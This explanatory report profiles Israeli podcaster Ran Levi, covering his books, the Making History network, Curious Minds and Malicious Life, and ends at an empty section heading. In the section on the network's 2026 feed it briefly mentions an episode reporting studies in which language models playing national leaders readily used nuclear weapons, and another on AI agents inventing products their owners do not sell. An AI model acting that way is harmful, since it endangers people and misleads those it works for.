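# Ran Levi: Israeli engineer, science writer and podcaster

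## Engineering career and Hebrew science books

Ran Levi is an Israeli science writer and podcaster who trained and worked as an electronics engineer. He has written three popular books in Hebrew but is best known for his podcasts. In 2007 he started Making History (Hebrew: Osim Historia), a show about science, technology and history that was one of the first Israeli podcasts. Because of the show, Miklosz (2016) introduced him to American readers in *Israel's biggest name in podcasting*. Levi has also hosted two shows in English, Curious Minds and Malicious Life, a history of cybersecurity made with the security company Cybereason.

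A podcast is a series of audio episodes that people download or stream over the internet and play when they like. Most listeners use an app that checks a public list of episodes, called a feed, and collects new ones automatically. Podcasters usually measure their audience in downloads, which are recorded requests for an episode's audio file. Someone who fetches the same episode on a phone and a laptop may produce two downloads, and an app may fetch an episode that nobody plays, so a show can have fewer listeners than downloads. A branded podcast, such as Malicious Life, is a show that a company pays for and puts its name to, usually with an outside producer making it.

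### Navy, Technion, industry

Little is documented about Levi's early life. The fullest short account is on the Curious Minds website, where he writes that he was born in Israel in 1975, studied electrical engineering at the Technion (the technical university in Haifa) and worked as an electronics engineer and programmer for several Israeli high-tech companies. The page also lists a B.Sc. Neither this page nor later versions of the text include his employers' names, his graduation year or the date he left the profession.

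Levi traces his curiosity to an encyclopedia he read at home at the age of ten, and says he studied engineering after his compulsory military service. *Ran Levi breaks down big ideas for Curious Minds*, published by It's All Journalism, reports these details from his podcast conversation with the host Michael O'Connell. He did his military service in the Israeli Navy, and mentions his days as a ship's captain there when introducing a talk he gave to listeners in New York, released as episode 240 of Malicious Life.

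Levi is unlikely to have started work as a graduate engineer before about 2000. This is a rough estimate based on the usual length of service and study. Israeli men of his age began three years of military service at eighteen, officers generally served longer, and the Technion degree normally takes four years.

The end of Levi's engineering career is harder to date. An author's note under an article of his on Hayadan, an Israeli popular-science site, apparently from February 2008, describes him as an electrical engineer. Smashing Security, a British security podcast, still introduced him as an electronics engineer and software developer when he was a guest in 2019 and 2020, years after he and Dani Timor founded a podcast company in 2013. These labels may reflect his training as much as his job at the time. The founding of the company looks like the most natural turning point, but he may well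 have left engineering earlier or continued doing some of it for longer.

The same facts about Levi appear in many places, but the repetition does little to confirm them because much of the text is copied. The Curious Minds text reappears in the third person on the Malicious Life site. It accompanies *The Trojan Horse Affair* with a download count for August 2017, a 2019 episode with a count for October 2019, and appears again with a count for November 2023. Cybereason uses nearly identical sentences in *Celebrating Five Years of Malicious Life*. The Curious Minds, Malicious Life and Cybereason pages even share a joke, describing one of the books as covering all of science, "well, the important bits, anyway". The guest notice in Security Weekly's *Ran Levi, Podcast Israel Media* repeats the 2007 start and the three books in shorter form.

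All of this comes from Levi himself, and further copies of the note add no evidence. There is no particular reason to doubt his claims about a degree and some engineering jobs, which are ordinary and easy to check with the Technion or a former employer. The evidence for the books is stronger because other people published and sold them, and reviewed one of them.

### Perpetuum Mobile

Levi's first book was a history of perpetual motion machines, devices that would do work indefinitely without any supply of energy. He told It's All Journalism that he decided to write it in his mid-twenties, after several years of writing for himself. Maariv Library, a Hebrew publisher, released it as *Perpetuum Mobile*. By his account, it did not sell well, and when he heard about podcasts in 2006, he hoped they would do better. His account implies that the book came out before Making History started in 2007.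 The Hayadan author's note shows only that it was out by early 2008, and the biographical notes give no year.

Press reviews are lacking too. A few readers praised the book in the comments under the Hayadan article, and one called it nice and entertaining, but Levi was thanking people in the same thread, so this was a sympathetic audience.

Levi covered this material in a lecture at the Science Museum in Jerusalem, which he reused as a *Making History* script. Hayadan published it as *On the importance of error in science*, apparently in November 2007. This text is the closest available source for how he handles the material, though the book may treat these cases differently.

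Its central story is the wheel of Orffyreus, the pseudonym of Johann Bessler, who still has believers. Bobro, in *Project X*, recalls a father who spent at least forty years on his own machine, convinced that Bessler had already built one in the early 1700s. In Levi's telling, Orffyreus toured German towns with a wheel several metres across and several hundred kilograms in weight. After he gave it a light push, it sped up to about 26 turns a minute and kept turning while it drew water and lifted loads. A cloth hid the mechanism. Examiners locked the wheel in a sealed, guarded room for two months and found it still turning. Later a maid confessed to driving it with a device hidden under the floor. Orffyreus called her a liar, and Levi offers no proof either way.

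One can rule out the claim without knowing what was under the cloth. Suppose the wheel held shifting weights, as many such designs did. A mass m that drops through a height h gives up energy mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lifting it back takes the same amount. Knill, in *Perpetual Motion Machines*, a note for a Harvard mathematics course, makes the general point with line integrals. The work a force F does along a path is the integral of F · dr, and if F is a gradient field (the slope of some potential energy, as gravity is), this integral is zero around any closed path. After one full turn every weight is back where it began, so gravity has done no net work, however the builder arranged the weights. Friction at the axle takes energy on every turn, and the bucket of water takes more. A wheel that ran for two months and raised loads must have had another source of energy.

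Levi makes the same point with a restaurant example adapted from the physicist Richard Feynman. A customer orders hummus, chips and salad every day and pays fifty shekels. One day the bill is forty-five because the portion of chips was smaller. Another day it is fifty-five because the owner miscounted. Then the price is right but there is a schnitzel on the plate, and the customer remembers that a child at the next table did not want his. Each discrepancy comes from a change in the goods, a measuring error or a transfer that nobody saw. The example teaches well because it presents conservation of energy as bookkeeping and shows listeners how to look for the trick.

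He then gives examples of people doing that. Charles Redheffer exhibited a machine in Philadelphia and claimed that its large gear drove a small one. A boy of about fourteen noticed from the wear on the teeth that the small gear was driving the large one. The power came from a hidden spring. Redheffer moved to New York, where the engineer Robert Fulton heard that the machine ran unevenly, as it would if a person were turning it. Fulton pulled down part of the room and found an old man eating a sandwich behind the wall as he turned the machine.

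These stories are for a live audience, and they contain mistakes. Levi puts the old man on a bicycle half a century before the first one with pedals was made. He also credited Max Planck with telling Einstein to stop telling God what to do. A reader pointed out that it was Niels Bohr, and Levi thanked him for the correction.

Levi also argues in the lecture that the failures were useful. Hermann von Helmholtz, who formally stated the conservation law in the nineteenth century, could argue from the impossibility of perpetual motion only because so many people had tried and failed to achieve it. Levi concludes that without those inventors and frauds nobody could have established the law. The point about Helmholtz is fair and interesting, but the conclusion goes too far. In the same decade as Helmholtz's statement, James Joule was measuring how much mechanical work produces a given amount of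 heat, and his experiments would have supported the law even if nobody had tried to build a perpetual motion machine.

Levi distinguished fraud from honest error and was blunt where he suspected fraud. In the Hayadan lecture he saw every reason to believe that Dennis Lee, an American then selling rights to the future profits of a generator that supposedly needed no fuel, knew that the generator did not work. He was gentler with Thane Heins, a Canadian who said that his electric motor gave out more energy than it took from the wall socket. In the 2008 Hayadan article, Levi reported the claim, noted that no exception to the law of conservation of energy had ever been found, and allowed in the comments that Heins might simply be confused. A reader made the most useful technical objection, which was that Heins's video showed only the current going in. For an ordinary alternating supply, power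 is the voltage times the current times the cosine of the phase angle between them, so nobody can tell how much energy the motor is using without all three quantities. Another reader suggested the simpler test of unplugging the motor to see whether it kept running.

### The Little University of Science

The second book is the least documented. Levi describes it as a survey of all the sciences in bite-sized chunks. Gordon published it before the summer of 2013, since the publicity for his third book already lists it. No exact year, table of contents or reviews were found, so little can be said about its quality.

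### Battle of Minds

Levi's third book is קרב מוחות (*Krav Mochot*), subtitled "the malicious history of computer viruses" in translation. It was the forerunner of Malicious Life in subject and partly in name. Keter published the 381-page book in 2013 at a price of 98 shekels. Hayadan printed chapter 9 in full as *War on the Internet* (2013), in an English version that spells the author's name Levy. The Hebrew security magazine Digital Whisper carried the full opening chapter in its August issue, *גליון 44*, by Chorzevski, Levi and colleagues (2013).

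In the opening chapter, Levi disputes the film cliché of the virus writer as genius, arguing that many people of quite ordinary background repeatedly invented self-copying programs over several decades. His first example is Darwin, a game devised in 1961 by three Bell Labs researchers, Victor Vyssotsky, Douglas McIlroy and Robert Morris. Each man wrote a program, and the programs competed for space in a computer's memory, firing blindly at one cell per turn as in Battleships. A rule protected the first twenty cells of each program. McIlroy wrote one that could move and attack but occupied only eleven cells, which made it indestructible, so the players shrank the protected zone. Morris then wrote a program that recorded which shots had hit and passed that information to its copies. The game ended because the others could not find a way to counter it.

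The chapter then moves to Creeper, a program that Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 to move between machines on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and to Reaper, which a colleague wrote to find and remove it. The publisher advertised the book as the product of countless interviews. This chapter draws on at least one, since Levi quotes from his own conversation with Thomas.

The magazine's two editors, Nir Adar and Afik Castiel, warmly recommended the book in their introduction. They thought it was very well written and suitable for readers without a technical background, but complained that it left out Conficker, a major computer worm, as well as the virus-writing group 29A and the VX Heaven community. This is the only review by specialists available for this report, and its writer had read most of the book but not all of it. The praise is probably less reliable than the criticism, because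 Levi contributed to the issue and Keter was offering the magazine's readers a discount.

Chapter 9 covers attacks on infrastructure, mainly Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Levi explains step by step how it worked. When the worm reached a Windows computer, it checked for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. If Step 7 was there, the worm waited for a connection to one particular model of controller and copied itself across. It then looked for motor-speed regulators from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and for motors running at certain speeds. It acted only if everything matched, and after a delay of hours or months, repeatedly driving the centrifuges up to 1,410 revolutions per second, down to two and back to 1,064. Meanwhile, it intercepted any attempt to read the controller's code and showed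 the engineers the code they expected to see.

Levi infers from this that a state was probably behind Stuxnet. Criminals want as many victims as possible, but whoever wrote the worm had gone to great trouble to have very few. It also used four Windows flaws that nobody else knew about, each worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars on the black market, when one would have been enough to get in. A criminal would have kept or sold the other three. Someone who uses all four cares about succeeding on the first attempt, not about money.

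Levi is careful about saying which state was responsible. He cites the *New York Times* report of a joint American and Israeli operation and notes that neither government had confirmed it. He dismisses supposed clues in the code, such as a word that some analysts linked to the biblical Queen Esther, because anybody can plant a clue.

He is less careful about the size of the general threat. Levi warns in the chapter that attackers can take over water systems from anywhere on earth, and his first example is Maroochy Shire in Australia, where about 800,000 litres of sewage escaped in 2000. But the culprit, Vitek Boden, was a disgruntled insider who had worked for the company that installed the control system. He used a copy of its software and a radio transmitter that had to be within range, and the police caught him because things went wrong whenever he parked near a pumping station. Stuxnet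 supports the warning better, though Levi concedes that it is hard to know how far the worm set Iran back.

Levi does not seem to have published a fourth book. Smashing Security's guest note still called *Battle of Minds* his latest, and the Malicious Life note of November 2023 still credited him with three books. A recycled note is usually weak evidence, but somebody had updated the download figure in this one at least twice since 2017 and would probably have added a new title at the same time.

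## Making History and the Hebrew podcast network

Making History began in 2007 with a tiny audience. Levi told Miklosz in 2016 that he remembered being happy with 200 to 300 downloads, and that he now had 50,000 to 100,000 per episode. By the end of that decade, Making History was also the name of a network of more than a dozen shows, most of them with other hosts.

### The programme

An episode lasts about 45 minutes. Levi told It's All Journalism that he tries to get the story going before he reveals the subject, so that listeners are already curious by then. He thinks the mainstream media avoid topics such as quantum mechanics and the philosophy of mathematics because the names alone scare people. He has covered both on the show.

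Levi leaves a lot out of his episodes. He says he deliberately chooses what to ignore, including some important things, because not everything fits in 45 minutes. That seems a reasonable way to make a popular programme, but a listener cannot tell from the audio what he cut. The wording of an episode is easy to check, though. When a man who was using the show to improve his Hebrew asked for transcripts, Levi replied on the Curious Minds site that each episode had a link to its text.

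His model is Radiolab, an American science programme. He told Miklosz that he listens to every episode twice, once as a fan and once to work out how the producers built it. In *Tips and ideas from a leading podcast producer*, an episode of Podcasting Essentials, an Australian show about making podcasts, he says that editing is the least appealing part of the job but crucial for keeping listeners. The common mistakes he lists include hosts who belittle themselves and openings that fail to catch the audience's interest within thirty seconds.

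The description of an episode from 8 April 2026, on the network's feed at the hosting service Spreaker, gives some idea of how he promotes a story. It opens with a British air force saying that you don't have to be mad to be a pilot, but it helps. The episode is about the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when confusion and mistakes in the Israeli air force's command left Squadron 109 looking for its own ways to survive. Its pilots and engineers from the arms developer Rafael improvised operational and technical solutions during the fighting, but the description leaves out what these were. It also doesn't name the show, but it ends by wishing the audience pleasant listening and is signed "Ran", so the episode is almost certainly from Making History.

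### Dani Timor and PI Media

The podcast became a business in 2013, when Levi and Dani Timor founded Podcast Israel, now PI Media. Timor had an MBA from Manchester and many years of experience as an IT executive. On the Curious Minds site, he calls Levi his "podcast hero". Timor expected on-demand audio to replace mass media with what he calls "media of niche", but he admits it is hard to live on advertising and sponsorship in a country as small as Israel.

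Advertisers commonly pay podcasts by the thousand downloads. PI Media does not seem to have published its prices, but at an assumed 20 dollars per thousand, one advertisement in an episode with 50,000 downloads would earn 1,000 dollars. By this rough estimate, two such episodes a month with three advertisements each would bring in 6,000 dollars, which is enough for one presenter to live on but not enough to support a company with staff.

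To bring in more income, PI Media launched Curious Minds for English speakers in 2015 and made shows for paying clients. Startupim's *Podcast Israel Media* (2019), a start-up directory entry that someone at PI Media filled in, lists branded podcasts and other made-to-order audio for businesses in Israel and the United States. It also lists fifteen staff in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv, and zero investors, though the zero may only mean that nobody completed the field. Neither Timor nor the directory gives revenue figures, so it is unclear how much of the company's income came from clients and how much from advertising on its own shows.

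The company also added Hebrew programmes. According to Pealim's *10 Hebrew podcasts to listen to in your free time* (2019), a guide for Hebrew learners, Making History began as a single podcast by Levi and had grown into more than a dozen. The guide lists Attila Somfalvi and Yuval Dror among the hosts, and politics, religion, medicine and food among the newer subjects.

The network still covered a wide range of subjects in the spring of 2026. Its Spreaker feed, which collects episodes from all its programmes, carried ten between 23 March and 10 April. They included interviews about the partisan leader Abba Kovner and about the Jewish refugees whom Britain shipped back to Germany two years after the Holocaust. Other episodes covered income inequality, a treatment for trauma, the name of North Macedonia, a Japanese phrase with no exact translation, and AI agents that invent products their owners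 do not sell. One episode, in English, was for patients with a group of blood disorders and their families. It looks like work for a client, although the description does not name one.

Levi is the best-known person on the network, so it is easy to attribute other hosts' statements to him. An episode from 30 March reports studies in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises and readily used nuclear weapons, and its description calls the results horrifying. Pod Engine's *עושים טכנולוגיה*, a directory page for Dror's technology programme, lists the same episode on the same date. Dror, a lecturer and author who studies the sociology of technology, has presented the programme since May 2019. The alarm in the description is therefore his or his producers', and is not evidence of Levi's view.

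### Osim Atid

Levi hosts a second Hebrew series on the network, Osim Atid ("Making the Future"), in which he interviews experts. According to the description in Rephonic's *עושים עתיד עם רן לוי*, a directory page for podcast advertisers and prospective guests, "me, you and ChatGPT" will put the hardest questions about the future to the smartest people in Israel. The listed subjects include artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, education, defence, quantum computers and life elsewhere in the universe.

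It is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. The episode descriptions do not attribute any question to the chatbot, and a science journalist could easily have chosen the topics without it. In one episode Levi talks to the astrophysicist Avi Loeb, who has argued that an object that crossed the solar system in 2017 might be artificial. In another, the psychologist Lihi Peled-Avron discusses psychedelic drugs as a treatment for mental illness and the role of touch in communicating emotion. An episode on the job market starts from the claim that about forty per cent of workers considered changing employer during the pandemic, then covers working from home and AI tools.

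The most awkward guest was probably Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist at Duke University. In his introduction, Levi says that opponents of vaccination had threatened Ariely and that Ariely had recently been accused of faking research. Levi was right to include this, since listeners should know it before hearing Ariely explain human behaviour.

The series seems to have been short. Rephonic lists 22 episodes and a twice-monthly schedule, which would cover eleven months, but dates the launch to three years earlier. The series averaged 4.7 out of 5 from only 48 ratings and ranked 154th in Apple's technology chart for Israel. The descriptions include questions about what AI will do to work and society, but not Levi's own answer.

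### Five, fourteen and sixteen million downloads

Levi's biographical note has included a running total of downloads for Making History. The version on the Curious Minds site lists over 5 million as of May 2016. Two later versions on the Malicious Life site list over 14 million as of October 2019 and over 16 million as of November 2023. In the last column below, "over" is assumed to mean anything up to the next whole million.

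| Date | Total | Average per month since the previous total | Range allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | over 5 million | 45,000 to 50,000 (since 2007) | 45,000 to 59,000 |
| October 2019 | over 14 million | 220,000 | 195,000 to 244,000 |
| November 2023 | over 16 million | 41,000 | 20,000 to 61,000 |

Taken literally, the figures mean that the download rate fell by about four fifths after 2019, to slightly below the average for the first nine years, which include the period when Levi was pleased with 300 downloads. Rounding cannot explain a change this large. At its earlier pace, the show would have reached nearly 25 million downloads by November 2023.

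Levi's other figures are some help in checking this, but they conflict unless he was releasing an episode every week. He gave Miklosz a figure of 50,000 to 100,000 downloads per episode, and gave It's All Journalism the same range per week. He mentioned no schedule with either. Nine million downloads between May 2016 and October 2019 come to about 50,000 a week, the bottom of the weekly range. On a fortnightly schedule, that is about 100,000 for each new episode, the top of the per-episode range. Either version could therefore be right. The true figure per new episode would be lower, because people also download old ones.

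The two million downloads in the later period do not fit a figure of 50,000 per episode. At that rate they would cover only forty episodes, fewer than one a month for four years, even if nobody downloaded older episodes. If a new episode came out every fortnight, each would have had about 19,000 downloads. The network's feed in the spring of 2026 has one episode signed by Levi in nineteen days, which suggests that his episodes then came out fortnightly or less often, but this is weak evidence for the years before 2023.

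The most mundane explanation is that the number is wrong. Whoever updated the note may have changed the date but guessed the total or reused an old one, in which case the show itself need not have changed.

A change in counting could have the same effect. Some hosting services are stricter than others about discarding repeated requests from the same device, so moving to a stricter one would lower the count even if the audience stayed the same. The scope may also have changed, since Pealim was using the name Making History for the whole network by December 2019. If the 14 million included other shows and the 16 million did not, the growth of Levi's own programme would look much smaller than it was. However, both versions of the note attribute the total to the podcast he created in 2007, which is some evidence against this.

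Some of the audience may also have moved to YouTube, where the network now invites people to watch episodes. Download counts don't include those viewers.

Alternatively, fewer people may have been listening. Levi had taken on other programmes by then and may have released fewer episodes of this one, and Hebrew listeners had much more to choose from than in 2007. According to a blog post by the advertising company Outbrain about its work for Curious Minds, Levi and Timor felt they had reached all the Hebrew speakers they could. This does little to explain the fall, because they held that view before they launched the English show in 2015, and downloads grew fast after that. An audience that has stopped growing also goes on downloading at the same rate.

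Monthly logs from the hosting services would settle whether the show declined, but PI Media does not appear to have released any. Without them, the 16 million figure is usable as a rough lifetime total, but the rate of growth between the published figures is poor evidence of a decline.

### "The most successful podcast in Israel"

This description comes from Levi, who used it on the Curious Minds site and in his conversation with It's All Journalism. Podcasting Essentials calls Making History Israel's most listened to podcast, but gives no figures and may have taken the phrase from Levi, its guest.

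Samuel-Azran, Laor and Tal (2019), in *Who listens to podcasts, and why?*, studied the audience of what they call Israel's most popular podcast. They put a survey on the platforms that carried it, received 960 responses and interviewed 100 respondents. Most listeners were men, under 45, highly educated and, by their own account, well paid. Nearly half worked in high-tech. Listeners mainly wanted to learn, but they also listened for entertainment, to have something to tell their friends and, in some cases, to fall asleep.

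Their abstract does not name the show. *It's the platform* (2023), a follow-up paper on sports podcasts, describes it as a podcast about history. Making History fits, especially with so many engineers in the audience, but Yuval Malchi's popular Hebrew history podcast is also a candidate. Even if the show is Levi's, the abstract gives no ranking or audience figures to support "most popular".

Samuel-Azran and colleagues also go too far when they treat these respondents as typical of Israeli podcast listeners and warn that podcasts may widen social gaps. If the programme was Making History, its focus on science and technology would attract engineers in any medium. The survey also covered only people who chose to answer it. The follow-up paper sensibly asked whether the same pattern held among sports fans.

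Apple's podcast charts are evidence of Making History's popularity that does not depend on Levi's own account. In early June 2026, the show ranked first on Apple Podcasts' *Science* list for Israel, ahead of a psychology podcast, a programme from the public broadcaster Kan, and the podcasts of the Weizmann Institute and Tel Aviv University. An older, undated copy of Apple's science chart at Chartable also has the network first. That copy lists publishers but not shows, so the top entry was probably Making History but could have been another of the network's programmes.

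First place on such a list doesn't show how large a podcast's audience is. Apple ranks shows by recent activity in its own app and does not publish the underlying numbers, so the leader may be ahead by a handful of listeners or by tens of thousands. Listening on Spotify or YouTube is not counted. Apple Podcasts' *History* list for Israel has a Kan series on the twentieth century at the top, a British show second and Malchi fourth. Levi's show is in the science category, so these lists don't show how he would rank against them or against the leading news podcasts.

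The charts are good evidence that Making History leads its category among Apple's users in Israel, and it may well have been the country's most popular podcast at some point in the 2010s. No comparative figures show that it is the "most successful in Israel" today.

### Levi's role in 2026

Levi was still presenting Making History nineteen years after he started it. The April episode has his signature, and the June chart has his name in the show's title. His position at PI Media is less clear. He appears as executive editor in the Malicious Life note with the 2019 total and as co-founder in the one with the 2023 total. A founder keeps that title whether or not he still runs anything, so the change may mean that he had stepped back from editing other people's shows, or only that someone preferred the more impressive title. The June chart is the latest dated evidence of his Hebrew work, and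 there is no sign of a change later in the year.

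## The English-language podcasts Curious Minds and Malicious Life

Levi has hosted two English-language podcasts, neither of which still releases episodes. PI Media launched Curious Minds in 2015, and the podcast's last listed episode is from September 2017. Malicious Life began in the summer of 2017 with Cybereason's backing and ran for 265 episodes, the last in December 2024.

### Curious Minds

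Curious Minds adapted Making History for American listeners. Levi presented it with Kelly O'Laughlin, whom the show's Apple Podcasts page lists as the author of *A Highly Sensitive Person's Life*. He told It's All Journalism that people can understand the deeper ideas of economics without knowing the subject, or how the genome works without being scientists, as long as they are curious and open to new ideas.

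Episodes listed on the Curious Minds site cover the plague, arsenic poisoning, LSD, German submarines, the lost ancestor of English and Persian, and the carpenter who worked out how to find longitude at sea. Many others are about computing, including two on whether software bugs are inevitable, which use the baggage system at Denver airport and a failed FBI project as examples. Levi told a listener that he did the historical research mainly from books and articles, and that his engineering background made most of the technical explanations easy.

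He also tried other formats. Astronomy Shorts were brief episodes that he suggested people listen to with their children, and Heroes of Podcasting was a series of five interviews. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, appeared in two episodes on the subject. In *All posts by ranlevi*, Levi offered the second in Ogg, a patent-free audio format, as well as the usual MP3, presumably to please Stallman. The show's first episode, a pilot about rogue waves, is missing from the list. Levi told a listener who asked about it that he had hidden it because he didn't like its quality.

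### The Dark Avenger

PodcastAI's *Curious Minds Podcast* lists no episodes between 4 February and 29 June 2017. The 29 June episode, "The Dark Avenger", came from Levi's next show. It starts with a message found in a computer virus in 1989, "Eddie lives… somewhere in time!", and follows a young Bulgarian researcher's hunt for the author. Its guests were Vesselin Bontchev, who had begun writing free antivirus programs in Bulgaria in 1988, and the British security blogger Graham Cluley.

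The story suited either show because it was technological history told as a detective story. The Curious Minds post announced a return from a "short break" and linked to more episodes of Malicious Life, so the new show was probably online by then, twelve days before Cybereason announced it.

Curious Minds had only two more episodes, one in July about a lost manuscript of Archimedes and one on 2 September about the Mir space station. On 6 September, Cybereason released the seventh episode of Malicious Life early to celebrate the show's success. Levi does not seem to have explained why Curious Minds stopped. The dates suggest that he lacked time for two English shows and chose the one made for a client.

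### From six episodes to 265

On 11 July, Cybereason (2017) announced a "syndicated and co-produced" first season of six episodes, each about 30 minutes long. The episodes ranged from the first virus to the ransomware of 2017, which locked victims' files until they paid. They covered much the same topics as Levi's book *Battle of Minds*. Besides Bontchev and Cluley, the guests included Stephen Cobb, a veteran security researcher, and Uri Sternfeld, a lead researcher at Cybereason, the show's sponsor, who had developed its anti-ransomware program.

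The show quickly reached number 17 among technology podcasts on iTunes, according to Cybereason's *'Malicious Life' Earns Top 20 iTunes Ranking* (September 2017), and Cybereason (2019) put it at number 7 in January 2019. Every episode on the show's website from episode 22 onward belongs to the third season.

The early audience was smaller than those rankings might suggest. In February, Cybereason (2018) reported over 100,000 downloads in total. At least nine episodes were probably out by then, counting a three-part story on Stuxnet, and no more than 21. That is roughly 5,000 to 11,000 downloads per episode, whereas Levi had been reporting 50,000 or more for Making History. Cybereason's publicity also calls for some caution, because it used the same "recent" iTunes review to illustrate the show's popularity in September 2017 and again five months later.

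The largest audience figure comes from the sponsor too. Cybereason's *Malicious Life Wins Big at the 17th Annual People's Choice Podcast Awards*, a post about an award from September 2022, includes the company's standard description of the show, which gives a monthly audience of "over 200,000 and growing". Cybereason does not define "audience". If it meant downloads, and the show released about four episodes a month, each episode would have had around 50,000 downloads, and many of the same people would have downloaded all four. The figure is good evidence that the show had grown a lot since 2018, but not that 200,000 different people listened.

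That award was for technology podcasts, and the public nominated the shows. The same year, Malicious Life won the European Security Bloggers Network's prize for best podcast by a security vendor.

Levi was the voice of Malicious Life but not its only writer. Nate Nelson, the senior producer, says in his note for *Season 3 / Episode 173* that he writes and produces the show. In that episode, a question session for the show's fifth anniversary, one question was why Nelson kept putting weird names into the scripts, so he evidently drafted at least some of what Levi read out. Hadas Drukker of PI Media ran the social media accounts, and Cybereason's *Listener's Survey Special* credits Eliad Kimhy as one of the top producers. In that episode, Kimhy and Levi discussed what listeners liked and disliked, including Levi's accent.

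### How Levi and Nelson made episodes

Besides studying Radiolab and choosing what to leave out, Levi relies on narrative. In his introduction to episode 108 of Malicious Life, he calls it the best way to communicate complicated technical topics. But a good story takes time to research and write. After two large attacks in quick succession, on customers of the software company SolarWinds and on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, he brought back B-sides, an older format of short interviews about current events or subjects that did not fit the main episodes.

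The main episodes used only pieces of each interview. In *Ran Levi interviews Graham Cluley on the Malicious Life podcast*, Cluley recalls discussing the early antivirus industry, his own career, changes in cybercrime and his personal reason for abhorring Facebook. That was far more than would fit in a half-hour story about one virus writer. The team sometimes released the full recording, as when it put the uncut interview for its story on the hacker group L0pht on YouTube.

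Levi gave his fullest account of the craft in his New York talk, which came out as a 47-minute episode on 30 April 2024. In his introduction to Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 240*, he calls the techniques universal, found in blockbuster films as well as podcasts, and recommends them to anyone who has to give a talk on a complex subject. He also says that he and Nelson craft the stories together.

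### "Weev, Part 1"

An episode from 27 November 2024 illustrates the method. It covers the trial of Andrew Auernheimer, an American internet troll known as weev, after he and an associate exposed the email addresses of 114,000 iPad owners. The case depends on a technical detail that Levi has to explain before his listeners can follow the legal argument.

In the transcript of Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 257*, Levi begins in 2011 with Tor Ekeland, who has left the theatre for a corporate law firm, hated it, and set up as a criminal defence lawyer with no experience and no clients. Ekeland is nearly forty, broke and drinking, and his marriage is failing. His wife, a photojournalist, is covering the Occupy Wall Street protest when she gets talking to a man with an inflammatory sign about Zionists. Levi introduces weev only at this point. The episode's title names weev but doesn't reveal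 the connection to Ekeland.

Levi then goes back to weev's childhood. At ten, weev found a bug in an online game, made himself an unbeatable character and killed all the other players. Levi follows this almost funny story with a serious one from 2007, when weev posted the home address and Social Security number of Kathy Sierra, a blogger and programming instructor, and encouraged others to harass her. She received hundreds of rape and death threats and disappeared from the internet for about six years. Levi deliberately gives listeners good reason to dislike weev before he reaches the court case, because he wants to ask how people should feel when a bad person fights for a good cause.

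Levi begins the technical part with Daniel Spitler, a member of weev's group, who wanted the cheap data plan that AT&T offered for the iPad but could not afford an iPad. Levi follows Spitler's attempts to get the plan anyway and explains each term when Spitler encounters it. To save customers typing, AT&T's system used the unique number on each SIM card to fill in the customer's email address on the login form. Spitler discovered that the system would also supply other people's addresses from their SIM numbers, without asking for a password. Weev took charge of the publicity, and the FBI arrived a few weeks after the story broke.

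The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorised access to a protected computer, and Ekeland considers "unauthorised access" very vague. Prosecutors compared the pair to men who walk through a neighbourhood trying doorknobs and then go through the drawers. Ekeland argued in defence that anyone can look at what a company has left on the open web. He cites an earlier case in which a woman lied about her age on MySpace, and warns that if breaking a website's terms were a crime, lying about one's weight on a dating site would be one too.

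The doorknob comparison is weak because a public web server, unlike a private house, exists to answer strangers. Ekeland's comparison with a Google search also has a problem: Spitler's requests worked only because he disguised them as coming from an iPad, and people searching Google do not normally pretend to be using a different device. Levi includes this point in his summary of the prosecution's case.

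The jury took two hours to convict. At the sentencing, weev told Ekeland to ask for the maximum sentence because it would bring the most publicity. Levi covers the appeal in the second part.

The episode tells its story very well, but its reporting leans towards the defence. Ekeland, who is funny and self-deprecating, is the only guest, and listeners hear the other side only in Levi's paraphrase. Levi doesn't challenge Ekeland's claim that about 99 per cent of federal criminal trials end in conviction. In a typical recent year, roughly one in six federal defendants who go to trial is acquitted. Fewer than 1 per cent of all federal defendants are acquitted, but that is mostly because so few go to trial. Levi also gives Sierra's age in 2007 as 57, apparently by confusing it with her year of birth, 1957. Neither mistake affects the story much, but the first makes Ekeland's plan to lose at trial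 and win on appeal sound more inevitable than it was.

### Cybereason's role

Cybereason paid for Malicious Life, but descriptions of the arrangement vary. The 2017 announcement called the show "co-produced". According to the show's *About Us* page, Cybereason both sponsored and produced it, while the *Sponsors* page has the phrase "brought to you by" next to an advertisement for the company's products. The difference matters because a sponsor may only be buying a mention, whereas a producer can normally decide what goes in. Neither Cybereason nor PI Media seems to have published a contract or said publicly who approved the scripts. Levi called the show "our vision" in the 2019 press release, which could mean his team's or the client's.

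In episode 108, Nelson interviewed Israel Barak, Cybereason's head of information security, about the Exchange attack. Most of the interview is a clear explanation of what happened. Nelson's last question was what the industry could learn. Barak answered that traditional antivirus measures and intelligence about known threats were not enough, and he recommended behaviour analytics, software that looks for abnormal activity on a company's machines. He named three product categories, two of which Cybereason sold. Nelson did not ask about cost or alternatives, and Levi signed off immediately afterwards. The advice may well have been sound, and Levi had introduced Barak as a Cybereason employee, but it was still a sales argument in the most prominent place in the interview.

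Cybereason's people appeared mostly in B-sides like this one, rather than in the narrative episodes. Two more B-sides came out in November 2024, one with an executive discussing the exploding pagers in Lebanon and the other about a hacking tool that the company's researchers had found. RedCircle, the show's hosting service, lists twenty episodes from August 2023 to April 2024, none with a description that mentions Cybereason or its staff. Other episodes covered the ciphers of Mary, Queen of Scots, food stamp fraud and the Church of Scientology's infiltration of the American government. For the anniversary session, the team linked to sixteen stories and interviews, none about an investigation by Cybereason.

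This makes it unlikely that the company treated every episode as an advertisement, but it is weaker evidence of editorial freedom. Cybereason wanted security professionals to hear its name regularly, and a good story about Scientology achieves that as well as one about antivirus software. A sponsor's influence would be easier to see in stories that the team rejected or softened, and the published episodes don't show which stories those were. Levi and Nelson clearly had a lot of freedom to choose subjects, but it is unknown whether they could have made an episode that embarrassed Cybereason.

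There may have been other income by the end. RedCircle's descriptions include an invitation for advertisers to inquire, but this looks like standard text and does not show that anyone bought a slot.

### Has Malicious Life ended?

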